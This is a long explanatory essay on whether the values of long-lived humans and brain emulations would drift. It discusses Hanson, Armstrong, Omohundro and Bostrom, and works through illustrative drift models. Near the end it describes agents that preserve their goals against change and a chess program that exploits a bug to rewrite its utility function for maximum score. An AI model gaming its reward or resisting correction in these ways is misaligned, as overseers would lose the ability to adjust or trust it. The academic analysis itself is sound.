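# Would the values of long-lived or uploaded minds stay the same?

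## What it means for the values of a long-lived or uploaded mind to drift

Value drift is a change in what a mind ultimately cares about that the mind did not choose and would not endorse if it thought the matter through. People have always changed as they grew older, but no recorded lifetime has exceeded 122 years, and nobody has yet been able to adjust their own brain at will. Two imagined technologies would remove those limits. Medicine might keep a human body and brain young for centuries, and engineers might copy a human brain into a computer. Writers disagree about whether such a person would still want what they wanted at the start, partly because they use "drift" to mean several different things.

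### Two kinds of mind

The first case is a woman whom doctors keep at a biological age of thirty for 500 years. If she had been born in England in 1526, she would have been thirty when Queen Mary's government was burning Protestants at the stake, and she would be reading today's news with the same brain, repaired many times. Psychologists have never followed anyone for even a quarter of that time.

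The other kind of mind is a whole brain emulation, or upload, a computer program that copies a particular brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes several ways to make one. Technicians might freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model. Or tiny devices might each learn to imitate one neuron and then replace it, until no biological neurons remain. Suppose a man called Tom is uploaded at sixty. The people who run the emulation could make a hundred copies of him, pause him for a year, save his state on Friday and restart it on Monday, speed him up, or change the strength of a single connection in his emulated brain.

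An emulation has to reproduce the causes of a person's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. The report calls such a model a simulation, because it matches a person's outputs without reproducing their causes. The model might recite the diarist's loyalties perfectly without helping us predict how two centuries of new experience would have changed them.

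Experience can alter a mind's values because of plasticity, the capacity of a brain or emulation to change its connections and settings, whether through experience or direct editing. Zanichelli and colleagues require full plasticity, including the growth and pruning of connections, even of a minimal emulation, and their scale for complete models extends to learning over years. A copy with frozen connections would be safe from most kinds of drift, but it couldn't form lasting memories in the way a brain does, so it would be a poor model of someone living on.

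Nobody has reached that point even with an insect. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes the largest whole-brain wiring map so far, which covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fruit fly. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

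No existing brain model can test a claim about value drift, because the models lack the parts through which a mind's concerns would change. A wiring map records how many connections run between two neurons but not the exact strength of each (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of a fly's brain steering a simulated body towards food. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), lists plasticity, learning and hormonal change among the things largely missing. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a model without an individual's memories or connection strengths is generic, and so not an upload. Evidence about value drift therefore has to come from people and from argument.

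### Four things that go by the name of drift

A terminal value is something a mind cares about for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants as a means. For example, the philosopher Agnes Callard argues on the podcast Minds Almost Meeting that someone who tries to enjoy exercise because it is healthy has found a better way to serve their old value of health, rather than taken on a new value. Here, "values" without an adjective means terminal values.

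LessWrong's *Value drift* defines the term more loosely, as change over time, often unintended, in the values or goals of a person or an AI system. Nearly everybody drifts by that definition, and it is hard to say why anyone should mind. The narrower definition, which includes a condition about endorsement, covers only the changes that the earlier person would have had reason to fear.

Ruth, a hypothetical thirty-year-old, eats no meat. She cares for its own sake that animals do not suffer, and she also thinks killing them is wrong in itself. Fifty years later, still in good health, she orders lamb. Here are four ways this might have happened.

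In one version of the story, the lamb was grown from cultured cells, and Ruth has learned that no animal suffered or died for it. She still cares about exactly the same things and has changed only how she pursues them.

In another case, Ruth spent years considering whether a painless death wrongs a creature that makes no plans, and decided that it does not. She minds suffering as much as ever and buys only from farms she has visited. She has lost one of her terminal values, but this is change endorsed on reflection, because Ruth at thirty would have come to agree if given the same arguments and the time to weigh them.

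Or suppose Ruth's values drifted in the narrow sense. She moved to a sheep-farming valley, married there, and stopped thinking about the subject. No argument persuaded her; her concern faded over four decades of dinners. At thirty, she would have been dismayed to learn how she had changed.

Finally, a disease may have destroyed part of her frontal lobes, so that she no longer feels much for any creature, including her own children. Strictly, the definition of drift covers this too, since she neither chose the change nor would have endorsed it. But it should have a separate name, damage, because she has lost some of her ability to care and deliberate, and the obvious response is to treat her.

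Her friends see the lamb and hear what she says about it. They can check the first history by asking the restaurant. The others are much harder to separate, because people defend the values they have now. A Ruth whose concern simply wore away may later come across the argument about painless death, find it convincing, and sincerely offer it as her reason. Damage in its early stages can pass for a change of heart. Ruth may be no better placed than her friends, since the person whose verdict counts is the Ruth of fifty years ago, and she is not available for questions. (A saved copy of an emulation would be, which is part of the appeal of keeping one.)

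The test is also vague. "On reflection" leaves open how long the reflection lasts and who supplies the arguments, and with enough skilled persuasion a person might come to endorse almost anything. "The earlier mind" leaves open which earlier mind is meant. Ruth at thirty might accept the values she will hold at eighty, and Ruth at eighty those she will hold at 130, and so on, yet Ruth at thirty could be appalled by the values she will hold at 500. An ordinary lifespan has few of these steps, but five centuries could have a great many, and a series of changes that each looked fine at the time might add up to drift as Ruth at thirty would judge it.

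### Three sources of change

Experience is the most familiar source of drift, since sensory input and thinking both alter the brain's connections. The second source is biological development and ageing, including puberty, hormonal shifts and the loss of cells, much of which would happen whatever life the person led. The third is direct editing, where someone deliberately changes a brain's structure or settings. This is called self-editing when a mind does it to itself. Psychiatric drugs and implanted electrodes are early and rather blunt forms of direct editing.

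None of these sources determines which of the four kinds of change will result. Ruth learned about cultured meat from experience, which also wore her down. An edit could carry out a decision she had thought about for years, or it could go wrong and damage her.

The first source of drift applies fully to the woman kept young for 500 years. She has finished growing up, and her doctors hold off most ageing, but they do so by intervening in her brain. If they replace lost cells or restore youthful plasticity, they may alter the tissue her values depend on.

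Chalmers considers a perfect upload, in which a computational element duplicates the input and output of each neuron. Such a copy would respond to any situation as the original would have done. It would therefore begin with the original's values and, if the copying captured plasticity, events would change it in the same ways. Chalmers is undecided on whether it would also be the same person. Uploading itself need not shift anyone's values. They start to shift afterwards, when the copy begins a life that the biological original would not have had, perhaps in a virtual body and among other copies.

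The upload has no cells to die and no glands to slow down, so it won't age unless programmers make it. A "digital twin" of a living patient's brain, by contrast, has to include ageing. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* stresses that such a model must keep up with a brain that learning, ageing and disease are constantly changing. Tom has no living brain to keep up with. If the programmers leave ageing out, he stays at the stage he had reached when they scanned him, with the plasticity of a man of sixty, until someone changes the settings. Aiming for a "faithful" copy doesn't settle whether they should leave it out, because a program that carried on with everything Tom's brain was about to do would also age him through his seventies and eighties, and might give him dementia.

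In exchange, the upload can be edited directly on a scale that surgery could never match. Every connection in Tom's brain is now a number in a computer's memory, and changing a number is easy, though knowing which one to change is harder. Uploading also exposes him to new kinds of damage, because programmers would have to approximate some of the biology, and an error too small to notice in the first week might matter after a few centuries.

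### Lived time and calendar time

The woman with the young brain needs 500 years to live through 500 years of experience. How long Tom needs depends on how fast he runs. At 100 times human speed he lives through 500 years in five, and at 1,000 times in six months. No current hardware could run him that fast. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulating a mammal's brain even at its natural speed strains memory and the links between processors. But this is an engineering limit, and the concept of an emulation doesn't require a particular speed.

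Running fast would change what Tom experiences. At 100 times human speed, a friend's ten-second pause would last about seventeen minutes for him. He would get only five years of outside news in five centuries of his own time, so he would probably spend most of that time with other fast minds, or alone. A small, fast society that people outside could barely follow would put pressure on his values. If someone checked once a year whether he had changed, a century would pass for him between checks.

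Pausing has the opposite effect. If Tom were switched off for 500 calendar years, he would wake with the values he had when he stopped, in a world that may no longer share them. Drift through experience therefore builds up in lived time, while everyone else has to deal with the results in calendar time. An edit can change values in almost no lived or calendar time.

### Where the positions part

Some writers expect values to drift in any mind that goes on learning, unless something prevents it. Others expect minds that can edit themselves to keep their values fixed, because an agent that loses a goal is less likely to achieve it. Sceptics accept that such minds would have this motive but doubt they would have the skill, since a mind that edited itself for another purpose, such as better memory, would change its values unintentionally. Others propose using saved copies of a mind's earlier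 states to keep it stable. Some would welcome part of the change, because they think nobody's values at thirty should govern them for five centuries.

These views are less opposed than they sound, since the first is mainly about minds left alone and the second about minds with powerful tools. One disagreement is about why people's values settle as they get older. If the cause is an ageing brain, the values of a woman who keeps a thirty-year-old's brain may never settle. If the cause is long commitments and habits, her values may be more stable at 300 than those of anyone alive today. Another disagreement is about whether values can be changed or protected separately from the rest of a mind. If they can't, Tom can't protect his values from change and still learn freely, nor can he be sure that improving his memory will leave his values alone. The last disagreement is philosophical: whether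 a mind with different values is still the same person, and so whether Tom at sixty has any right to decide what Tom should want 500 years later.

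## The case that values drift unless something holds them

The economist Robin Hanson argues that values drift by default, and that faster social change and longer lives will expose people to far more drift than anyone has yet seen. He uses "drift" loosely, to include changes that people would endorse. His evidence comes from whole societies, so it doesn't apply directly to Tom or to the woman with the young brain.

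### Hanson's argument

In a short essay on value drift, Hanson says three things shape events anywhere in the universe: what the actors want, how much power each has, and what nature allows. People may be happy enough with a change in the third, such as the discovery of a new medicine. They have more reason to worry when others come to want different things, or when power passes to people who already do.

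Hanson thinks that values have moved steadily further from where they began, and that the movement looks like a random walk. In a random walk, each step is random and doesn't depend on the distance already covered. Nothing pulls values back toward the start, so their likely distance from it keeps growing, and Hanson sees no obvious limit to it. If people care less about others' values the more those values differ from their own, and their concern falls off quickly enough, they should expect the distant future to look very wrong to them.

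Hanson expects values to change roughly in proportion to everything else in a society, and societies have been changing faster. Most of that speedup came in a few large jumps, when human culture, farming and industry began, and he thinks another could come within a few centuries. Values might therefore drift at one rate for a long time and then suddenly much faster. Longer lives add to the problem, because people in the past usually died before they saw enough change to bother them much.

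Human culture already shows that people can hold a very wide range of values. In Hanson's view, uploads would inherit this plasticity, so the existing causes of drift would remain. Uploads might also modify their brains directly, which could add a new cause.

He accepts that people who care little about the distant future, or who don't much mind others having different values, needn't worry about drift. He also thinks that a world government, which might be able to stop drift, would be too hard and too dangerous to attempt for now.

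For our purposes, the weakest part of the argument is the move from societies to individuals. England stopped burning heretics, but the people who had burned them died and were replaced by others who had grown up in different circumstances. We don't know how much of this change would have happened if nobody had died. The woman born in 1526 might have kept her opinions of 1556 while the country changed around her, or 470 years of new neighbours might have gradually changed them.

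### Which causes act inside one mind

Hanson lists several influences on value change, but only two directly alter what an individual cares about. One is internal drift, in which the values of creatures like us shift in complicated ways as we live. The other is culture drift, in which people's values change together. A copy of Tom who lived alone for 500 years would be exposed to internal drift but not to culture drift, because he would have no neighbours to change with.

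Two more causes can change which values are common or powerful without changing anyone's mind. Competition makes a value more common if the people who hold it keep winning important contests. Influence drift happens by luck, as when a war or an inheritance moves power from one group to another. Ruth's concern for animals could survive both intact, but she might end up living among people who don't share it.

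The rest of Hanson's list affects how fast values change and how much the change matters. Growth gives civilisation more influence over almost everything, so its values have larger effects. Context covers background conditions such as technology, wealth and a stable sun. Inertia slows change when existing values are tied to entrenched systems. Hanson seems to have institutions in mind here, but a single life can have something similar. If Ruth had run an animal sanctuary, with staff and friends who depended on it, her concern would probably not have faded over four decades of dinners.

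### Three models of drift

Whether drift has a limit depends on whether anything pulls values back, and on what it pulls them towards. Suppose technicians make a thousand copies of Tom on the same day, and the copies then live separate lives. Let x be a copy's position on a single scale, such as how much weight he gives to the suffering of animals, with every copy starting at zero. Let t be the time each has lived, in years, and let σ (sigma) be the strength of the random influences on him. The "spread" is the standard deviation of the copies' positions, roughly how far a typical copy is from the average. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of how fast anyone's values really change.

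In the first model, nothing pulls the values of Tom's copies back, so they follow a random walk. Each year's influences are independent of the last year's, so they partly cancel out. The variance, which is the square of the spread, grows in proportion to time and equals σ²t, so the spread is σ√t. If σ is 0.1 per √year, the spread is 1.0 after 100 years and 3.2 after 1,000. Living ten times as long only about triples the spread, but the spread never stops growing.

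The square root also makes it harder to show that change is speeding up. In this model the average speed over a period is σ√t divided by t, or σ/√t. That comes to 0.1 a year if we measure over one year and 0.01 a year over a century, although the process is the same. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, found similarly that measured rates of change in human technologies were slower over longer intervals. Historians tend to know recent changes year by year and ancient ones only by the century, so part of the acceleration that Hanson describes could come from measuring over different intervals. Perreault studied technologies rather than values, and his finding doesn't rule out a real acceleration.

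**A pull towards a common centre.** Suppose now that something draws every copy back towards the same point, c. It might be the biology that all humans share, or the opinion of the surrounding society. The strength of the pull is k, which is roughly the fraction of the gap that closes each year. In symbols,

dx = −k(x − c) dt + σ dW,

where dx is the change in a copy's position over a very short time dt, and dW is the random influence during that time. Mathematicians call this an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. Biologists use it for traits that natural selection keeps near an optimum, and *The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process with migration* (2016) gives the results we need, with α in place of k. The spread grows at first and then levels off at σ/√(2k), where the random influences push the copies apart as fast as the pull brings them together. If k is 0.02 per year, the spread never passes 0.5, even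 after a million years.

This keeps the group stable but does little to stabilize an individual's values. Consider a population of different people instead of copies of Tom. On average, each person's distance from the centre shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt), halving in about 35 years. The retest correlation, which measures how well people's rank on a value predicts their later rank (1 is perfectly, 0 is not at all), also shrinks. In a population whose spread has levelled off, it is about 0.14 after 100 years and less than 0.0001 after 500. A psychologist who surveyed these people once a century would find the same average and spread every time, but the people who cared most about animals would change.

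**A pull towards each person's own anchor.** The third model replaces the common centre with a separate anchor, *a*, for each person. This might come from their genes, their childhood, or a commitment around which they have built their life. *Detection of adaptive shifts on phylogenies using shifted stochastic processes* (2015) describes a biological version, in which the optimum depends on a species' ecological niche, so different lineages can settle around different points. Each person's values fluctuate around their own anchor indefinitely, and some of their original rank lasts permanently. If the anchors have a spread of A, the retest correlation never falls below A²/(A² + σ²/(2k)). With the same σ and k as before, and A set at 0.5, this minimum is 0.5.

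The table compares the models. The two spread columns describe copies of Tom, who in the third model all share his anchor and start there. The retest correlation columns describe a population of different people, whose starting positions have a spread of 0.5 in the first two models and whose anchors have that spread in the third.

| Model | Spread after 100 years | Spread after 1,000 years | Retest correlation after 100 years | Retest correlation after 1,000 years |
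|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Common centre | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Own anchor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

People's ranks last longer with no pull than with a pull towards a common centre, because random influences blur the differences between people in both cases, but a common pull also removes them. So if human nature or social pressure holds a long-lived person's values steady, it may hold them near that common centre rather than near the values the person started with.

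Hanson's claim that drift has no obvious limit fits only the first model. Surveys of whole populations can't distinguish the second from the third, because both produce a steady spread. To tell them apart, researchers would have to follow the same people for decades and see whether the retest correlation levels off above zero.

An anchor also has to stay fixed. If Tom's anchor is a set of connections in his emulated brain, someone could edit them. If the woman's is in tissue that her doctors keep replacing, it might shift a little with each repair. When an anchor shifts at random, the person's values drift as they do in the first model, only more slowly.

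### How a population can drift when nobody changes

Uploads would be easy to copy, and copying can transform a population's values even if no individual's values change.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that 1% of uploads love work for its own sake, the other 99% prefer leisure, and none of them changes its values. If employers make more copies of the work-lovers, so that their numbers grow 5% a year faster than everyone else's, the work-lovers will be half the population after about 94 years and more than 99% after 200. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that uploads had come to love work, although no upload's values had changed.

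The same thing can happen without anyone preferring one kind of mind to another. Archaeologists use a model of this sort to study how pottery styles spread. *Unbiased Cultural Transmission in Time-Averaged Archaeological Assemblages* (2012) defines drift as the result of people imitating some individuals and not others purely by chance. If technicians chose whom to copy by lottery and kept the total number of uploads fixed, every upload would eventually hold the same value. A value that 5% of uploads held at the start would have a 5% chance of becoming that value. This is close to what Hanson means by influence drift.

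Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that fast, cheap replication could once again make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values. He expected most uploads to value life even when it was hard or short, and to reproduce quickly while their wages fell. His later book *The Age of Em* describes such a world ("em" is his word for an emulation). Ems reproduce by exact copying, often in whole teams, and most are temporary copies, deleted after a short task. Few of those copies would live long enough for experience to change them much. Individuals might therefore drift very little, while selection changed the population quickly.

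Exact copying may also favour traits that evolution has rarely rewarded in humans. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) argues that it would encourage groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Hanson's *Forage vs Farm Future* (2010) similarly suggests that religious emulations might more easily accept deletion when a more efficient version of themselves came along.

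### Selection as a cure for drift

Hanson has since come to see selection as a possible cure for drift, though he now means something different by "drift". *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* is about norms and status markers, which are hard for people who live together to vary individually. He worries that such norms are moving away from whatever helps a culture survive and grow, and his main example is falling birth rates. He says cultures now change faster from within, face weaker selection and differ less from one another than they did a few centuries ago.

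Hanson asks whether digital minds would have the same trouble, and he measures their drift against the speed of their economy, which might double every few months or faster. Selection would probably be much stronger. If the law allowed people to make digital minds faster than the economy grew, wages would fall to subsistence level, and poverty, disease and war could again destroy groups with unhelpful norms. One reader of the essay asked whether a virtual world couldn't easily prevent all three. Hanson is less sure about variety. Cheap travel and communication would push digital minds towards a single culture, but different groups might handle the move from biological to digital life in different ways. He sees no reason for change from within to be very different, since digital minds made in our image would inherit both our reluctance to change and our admiration for people who campaign for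 it.

Humans might try to prevent change by keeping digital minds under strict control. Hanson thinks this could amount to slavery. It might also stop digital minds from forming their own cultures, so that their values and their owners' values kept drifting together until the digital minds revolted. He would rather let digital minds change their values about as much as humans would have changed theirs without digital minds, even if the change happened much sooner.

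Tom has little reason to welcome strong selection as a cure for drift. It would keep a culture's norms close to what helps the culture survive, and those norms might be nothing like the ones he cared about when he was uploaded. If he loves leisure, a return to subsistence wages would threaten his values more than a century of gentle cultural change would.

Writers disagree about how much selection would destroy. Bostrom's *The future of human evolution* (2004) describes scenarios in which unchecked evolution continues to produce complex and intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), he points out that fierce competition produced human kindness and friendship, because groups that cooperate tend to beat individuals who don't.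 He sees the danger in slack, meaning freedom from competitive pressure, which lets values drift into strange forms. But he says that cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions, including roughly equal power and repeated dealings between agents who remember one another. Some minds could become far more powerful than others, which would remove the first condition, and minds able to merge would fundamentally change how agents compete and cooperate.

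### Whether values and competition will separate

All of this assumes that a mind's values affect how well it competes. At present they do, since someone who loves work will usually earn more than someone who doesn't. But a sufficiently capable mind might be able to compete equally well whatever its values. If Tom loves leisure but can see that hard work wins, he could work as hard as any rival for a century and then spend his earnings on leisure. If every mind could do this, they would all compete in the same way, and selection would not favor any values over others. Their original values would then determine how they used the resources they had gained.

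The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this idea, known as the strategy-stealing assumption, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) and lists several ways it could fail. Some agents won't lie or steal even when doing so would win. Others may care only about growing as fast as possible, which lets them burn resources Tom would want to keep. Tom couldn't negotiate a truce with them, because a truce would give them nothing they want.

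One item on Carlsmith's list is that an agent that doesn't mind its values drifting needn't use resources to prevent it. Tom's plan works only if he still loves leisure when he stops working in a hundred years, and if all his copies do too. Suppose he uses 5% of his computing power to check them, while a rival who doesn't care what its copies want uses that 5% to make more of them. The rival's line will grow faster. Selection would then favour minds that don't guard their values, which are the minds most likely to drift. Competition could therefore make individuals' values change more, as well as changing which individuals there are.

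There is also some pressure to copy carefully. A mind that copies itself carelessly may soon have descendants who share nothing with it and may even turn against it, whereas careful minds leave descendants who resemble them. Competition might therefore favor a moderate degree of care, depending on how many resources checking takes, which nobody can estimate yet. If a mind could verify its copies using almost no resources, Tom's plan would probably succeed. A single authority strong enough to stop the contest would also remove the competitive pressure. Bostrom argues that under certain conditions the only remedy may be a globally coordinated policy to control evolution, though Hanson, as already mentioned, has doubts about world government.

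### Whether history wanders or has a direction

Hanson's case began with the claim that past values look like a random walk. He offers a possible explanation in *Beware Moral Fashion*. People gain status by starting new trends or joining them early, and they drop a trend once too many low-status people have taken it up. Discomfort and expense limit how far clothing can drift in this way, but Hanson thinks morals have no such limit.

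A reader of that essay objected that history seems to be moving in a particular direction. Many people would see the abolition of slavery and the growth of women's rights as part of a long trend. Hanson partly allows for this, since he calls moral change a "(not necessarily zero mean) random walk", meaning that the steps may lean one way on average.

A tendency to change in one direction makes a large difference over long periods. If values move in that direction at an average speed of m per year, the trend moves them mt over t years, while random changes with a standard deviation of σ per year spread them by σ√t. With σ at 0.1 and m at 0.01, the two are equal after 100 years. After 1,000 years, the trend has moved values 10 units and the spread is 3.2. The same process can therefore look random over one lifetime and like a steady trend over ten, so which of these we see in history will depend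 partly on how long a period we look at.

Hanson has himself collected evidence that cultural change has a direction. He believes that growing wealth is returning people to the values of foragers, who were more egalitarian than farmers. For *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), he asked three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, and to score each change as a move towards forager values, a move towards farmer values, or neither. Of the changes they could classify, 89% in the past century were towards forager values. The figures for the two centuries before that were 59% and 65%, and for 1400 to 1726 it was 37%. If the direction had been random, we'd expect about 50%. The figure for the past century is far from that, but 59% of a hundred or fewer changes is not. The models also chose the changes they scored, and may have picked ones that seem important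 to people today. If we take the figures at face value, the West has had a strong direction only in the past century, and before 1726 it was moving towards farmer values.

Surveys give firmer evidence, but over a much shorter time. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The countries' answers moved further apart on 27 of 40 questions. The spread of national views on whether homosexuality can be justified grew by 141%. The share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

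The countries' values grew further apart, as they would in a random walk, but they didn't move independently. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, Europe, Oceania and the Americas moved steadily towards tolerance and self-expression, while Asia and Africa stayed about where they were. Countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout, and neighbouring countries became more alike. The spread on those seven questions also stopped growing in the last few rounds of the survey. *Cultures and Persons* summarises earlier work by the political scientist Christian Welzel, who found that such values were rising in almost every nation sampled, though faster in knowledge economies. Across 49 nations, growing wealth predicted a shift towards these values, and the values also predicted growing wealth. Welzel had to fill gaps in the early data by extrapolation, which may partly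 explain why he found a more widespread rise than Jackson and Medvedev did.

All this looks more like values following people's circumstances than like aimless wandering. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Morris argues that each way of getting energy limits which kinds of society can succeed, and that each kind of society rewards particular values. Small foraging bands favoured people who valued equality, and large farming societies favoured those who valued hierarchy. In a column for PBS, he adds that our ways of capturing energy will probably change faster this century than ever before, and that our values will change with them.

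Values can drift in a particular direction without everyone ending up with the same ones. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. *Convergence and Compromise* treats this agreement as a reason to expect only very limited convergence. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them as means and still have quite different terminal values.

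If Morris is right, none of the three models quite fits, because the centre that pulls on people is moving. Suppose it moves by 0.01 a year and, as before, k is 0.02. Someone who starts at the centre will fall a little behind and then follow it at a constant distance of about 0.5. After 500 years the centre will have moved 5 units and they will have moved about 4.5. Almost all of that change will have come from the pull that kept them close to their neighbours, and very little from random influences. A weaker pull would have left them nearer to their original values and further from everyone around them. The woman born in 1526 would have had to resist her neighbours for centuries to keep the values she had at thirty. Tom would be following a different centre, set by the other fast minds around him, and their society could change its way of life several times in a calendar year.

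## The case that minds able to edit themselves would fix their values

In a short 2018 blog post, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong predicted that people who can fine-tune their own values will start to stabilise them, and that the more power they have over their own minds, the more stable their values will be. Hanson, by contrast, expects the values of uploads to keep drifting, because uploads would inherit human plasticity.

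Armstrong thinks people would fix their values partly in self-defence. Human values are malleable, and very capable AI systems may become good at manipulating them, possibly on behalf of other humans. Another reason is that if someone lives for centuries and does nothing about drift, their values may wander at random until they reach an attractor, a set of values that is easy to fall into and hard to leave. That person has no particular reason to expect those values to be ones they would approve of now.

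### Growing up and arguing in a world of fixed values

Armstrong says we would probably pity an old man with the values he had at eighteen, and seriously worry about one with the values he had at five. If people could stop their values from changing, such men might be normal. Someone's stage of life would show in their knowledge, possessions and position rather than in their values.

Many children would refuse adolescence if they could, and Armstrong doubts that society would force all of them through it. Some might remain pre-adolescent permanently. Parents might create babies who already had adult values, or design a way of growing up that didn't change values. Armstrong recalls that Bostrom once discussed "super-babies" with a baby's values and an adult's intelligence.

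Parents could fix a child's values with little risk that the child would grow out of them. A cruel sect could make its cruelty permanent, and humanity could split into incompatible factions, unless governments strictly controlled the creation of new minds.

Leaving a child's values open for a few years would cause a different problem. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), Armstrong describes how learning future values conflicts with following present ones, which gives artificial agents a motive to manipulate the learning. A clever ten-year-old who knew that her teachers' reports would determine her adult values might tell them whatever kept those values close to her current ones. Armstrong gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that has no such motive, but nobody knows how to make a child indifferent in this way.

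Adults from different groups would know they could never change one another's minds about morality. Armstrong thinks this might make them more relaxed together, since they would have no reason to shame or convert anyone. The groups would still have practical reasons to compromise. He also suspects that some of today's disagreements about values are really about facts, which makes them harder to keep up artificially, and that others are just tribal and might turn into long-term contracts.

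### The goal-preservation argument

Suppose someone offers Ruth a pill that would make her want to kill people, and truthfully promises that she would enjoy it and never regret it. Ruth refuses. The killer she would become would be glad she had taken the pill, but Ruth has to decide using the values she has now, and by those values the killings would be terrible. (A long series of pills that each changed her very slightly would be a harder case.)

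The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. Let u be what an agent values now, and u′ what it would value after a proposed change. If the agent keeps u, it will later choose the action a that it expects to do best by u. If it switches, it will choose a′, the action it expects to do best by u′. The agent hasn't switched yet, so it judges both futures by u, and

E[u(a)] ≥ E[u(a′)],

where E means the expected value. The inequality must hold, because a is by definition the best available action by u. Switching can never look better, and it looks worse unless the new values would lead to equally good actions.

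This argument assumes that the agent would have the same options and abilities whether or not it changed its values, that it predicts its own later behaviour correctly, and that it cares about its values only because of what they lead it to do. The argument also applies only to terminal values.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument about AI systems in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He called goal preservation a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, gives the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against everything it used to want. Omohundro expects self-editing agents to be very careful because, although a better algorithm would help them forever, a subtle change to their goals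 could also do permanent harm to those goals. He expects them to study themselves in detail and write their goals down explicitly before changing anything.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the same tendency "goal-content integrity" and argues that for software agents it is in a sense more fundamental than survival. If Tom cared only about protecting a forest, he could let the computer delete one of his copies as long as another carried on the work. It would be much worse for him if a copy survived but now wanted to sell the timber. Most people also want to survive for its own sake, so Tom would probably mind being deleted more than this example suggests.

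Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. It requires the agent to take the means to the goals it has, and an agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has that reason to pursue it, so it never acts irrationally by abandoning one. But Ruth would take the pill while she still had her old values, knowing what it would do. Even if taking it broke no rule of rationality, Armstrong's prediction requires only that people tend to act on the values they have. The objection seems stronger when values change without anyone making a decision. Ruth's concern for animals faded over four decades of dinners, and it would be hard to say at which dinner she made a mistake.

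### When an agent would agree to change

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its own terminal goals.

**Social signalling** can give a mind a reason to fix its values. Tom wants to borrow computing power for a century, and the lender can inspect his values. The lender will refuse if it sees that Tom would break his promise as soon as doing so benefited him, so Tom might make keeping his promises a terminal value and let the lender check. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a harsher example, in which an agent comes to value retaliation for its own sake, even when retaliating harms it, and shows this to its enemies so that they leave it alone. Either strategy works only if the change is real, so Tom can't plan to drop his new value once he has the loan.

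**Social preferences.** Other people may care what Tom's values are, and he may want to please or frustrate them. He may also have little choice but to change his values. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, that a defeated army's systems would give up some of their goals rather than be destroyed, and that a criminal system might agree to value obeying the law to avoid prison.

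An agent might have preferences about its own goals. For example, it might want to become motivated by compassion, rather than just behave as a compassionate person would.

**Storage space.** A detailed set of values takes up memory, so Tom might delete any elaborate preferences about a kind of situation that will almost certainly never arise again.

In each case the agent still decides by its present values, but it ends up with different ones, so it can follow the goal-preservation argument perfectly and still change a great deal. The social exceptions could matter a lot to uploads, because other people may be able to read their values directly. If wages fell to subsistence level, as Hanson expects, many uploads would be poor enough to consider accepting payment to change some of their values. We might hesitate to call this drift, since the upload agreed to it, but an upload that agreed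 only to avoid deletion barely endorsed the change.

### Which agents keep their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics. At each step their agent acts on the world and also chooses what its own utility function, or its way of choosing actions, will be at the next step. It receives between 0 and 1 units of utility per step and discounts the future by a factor γ (gamma), which is less than 1. A plan is therefore worth

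u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …,

which can't exceed 1/(1 − γ).

Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface. The program finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates plans.

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. It uses the bug to edit its utility function, because it expects to get the maximum score from then on. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep getting that score. An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present values but predicts its behaviour as though it could never change. Editing makes no difference to the scores it calculates, so it is indifferent to editing and may damage itself by accident. A *realistic* agent also uses its present values, but it correctly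 predicts what the edited version would do. It leaves its utility function alone because it would play worse chess after the edit.

| Agent | Whose values judge the future? | Does it foresee how an edit would change its choices? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future self's | Makes no difference | Edits its values so that anything satisfies them |
| Ignorant | Its present self's | No | May edit itself by accident |
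| Realistic | Its present self's | Yes | Makes only edits that are harmless by its present values |

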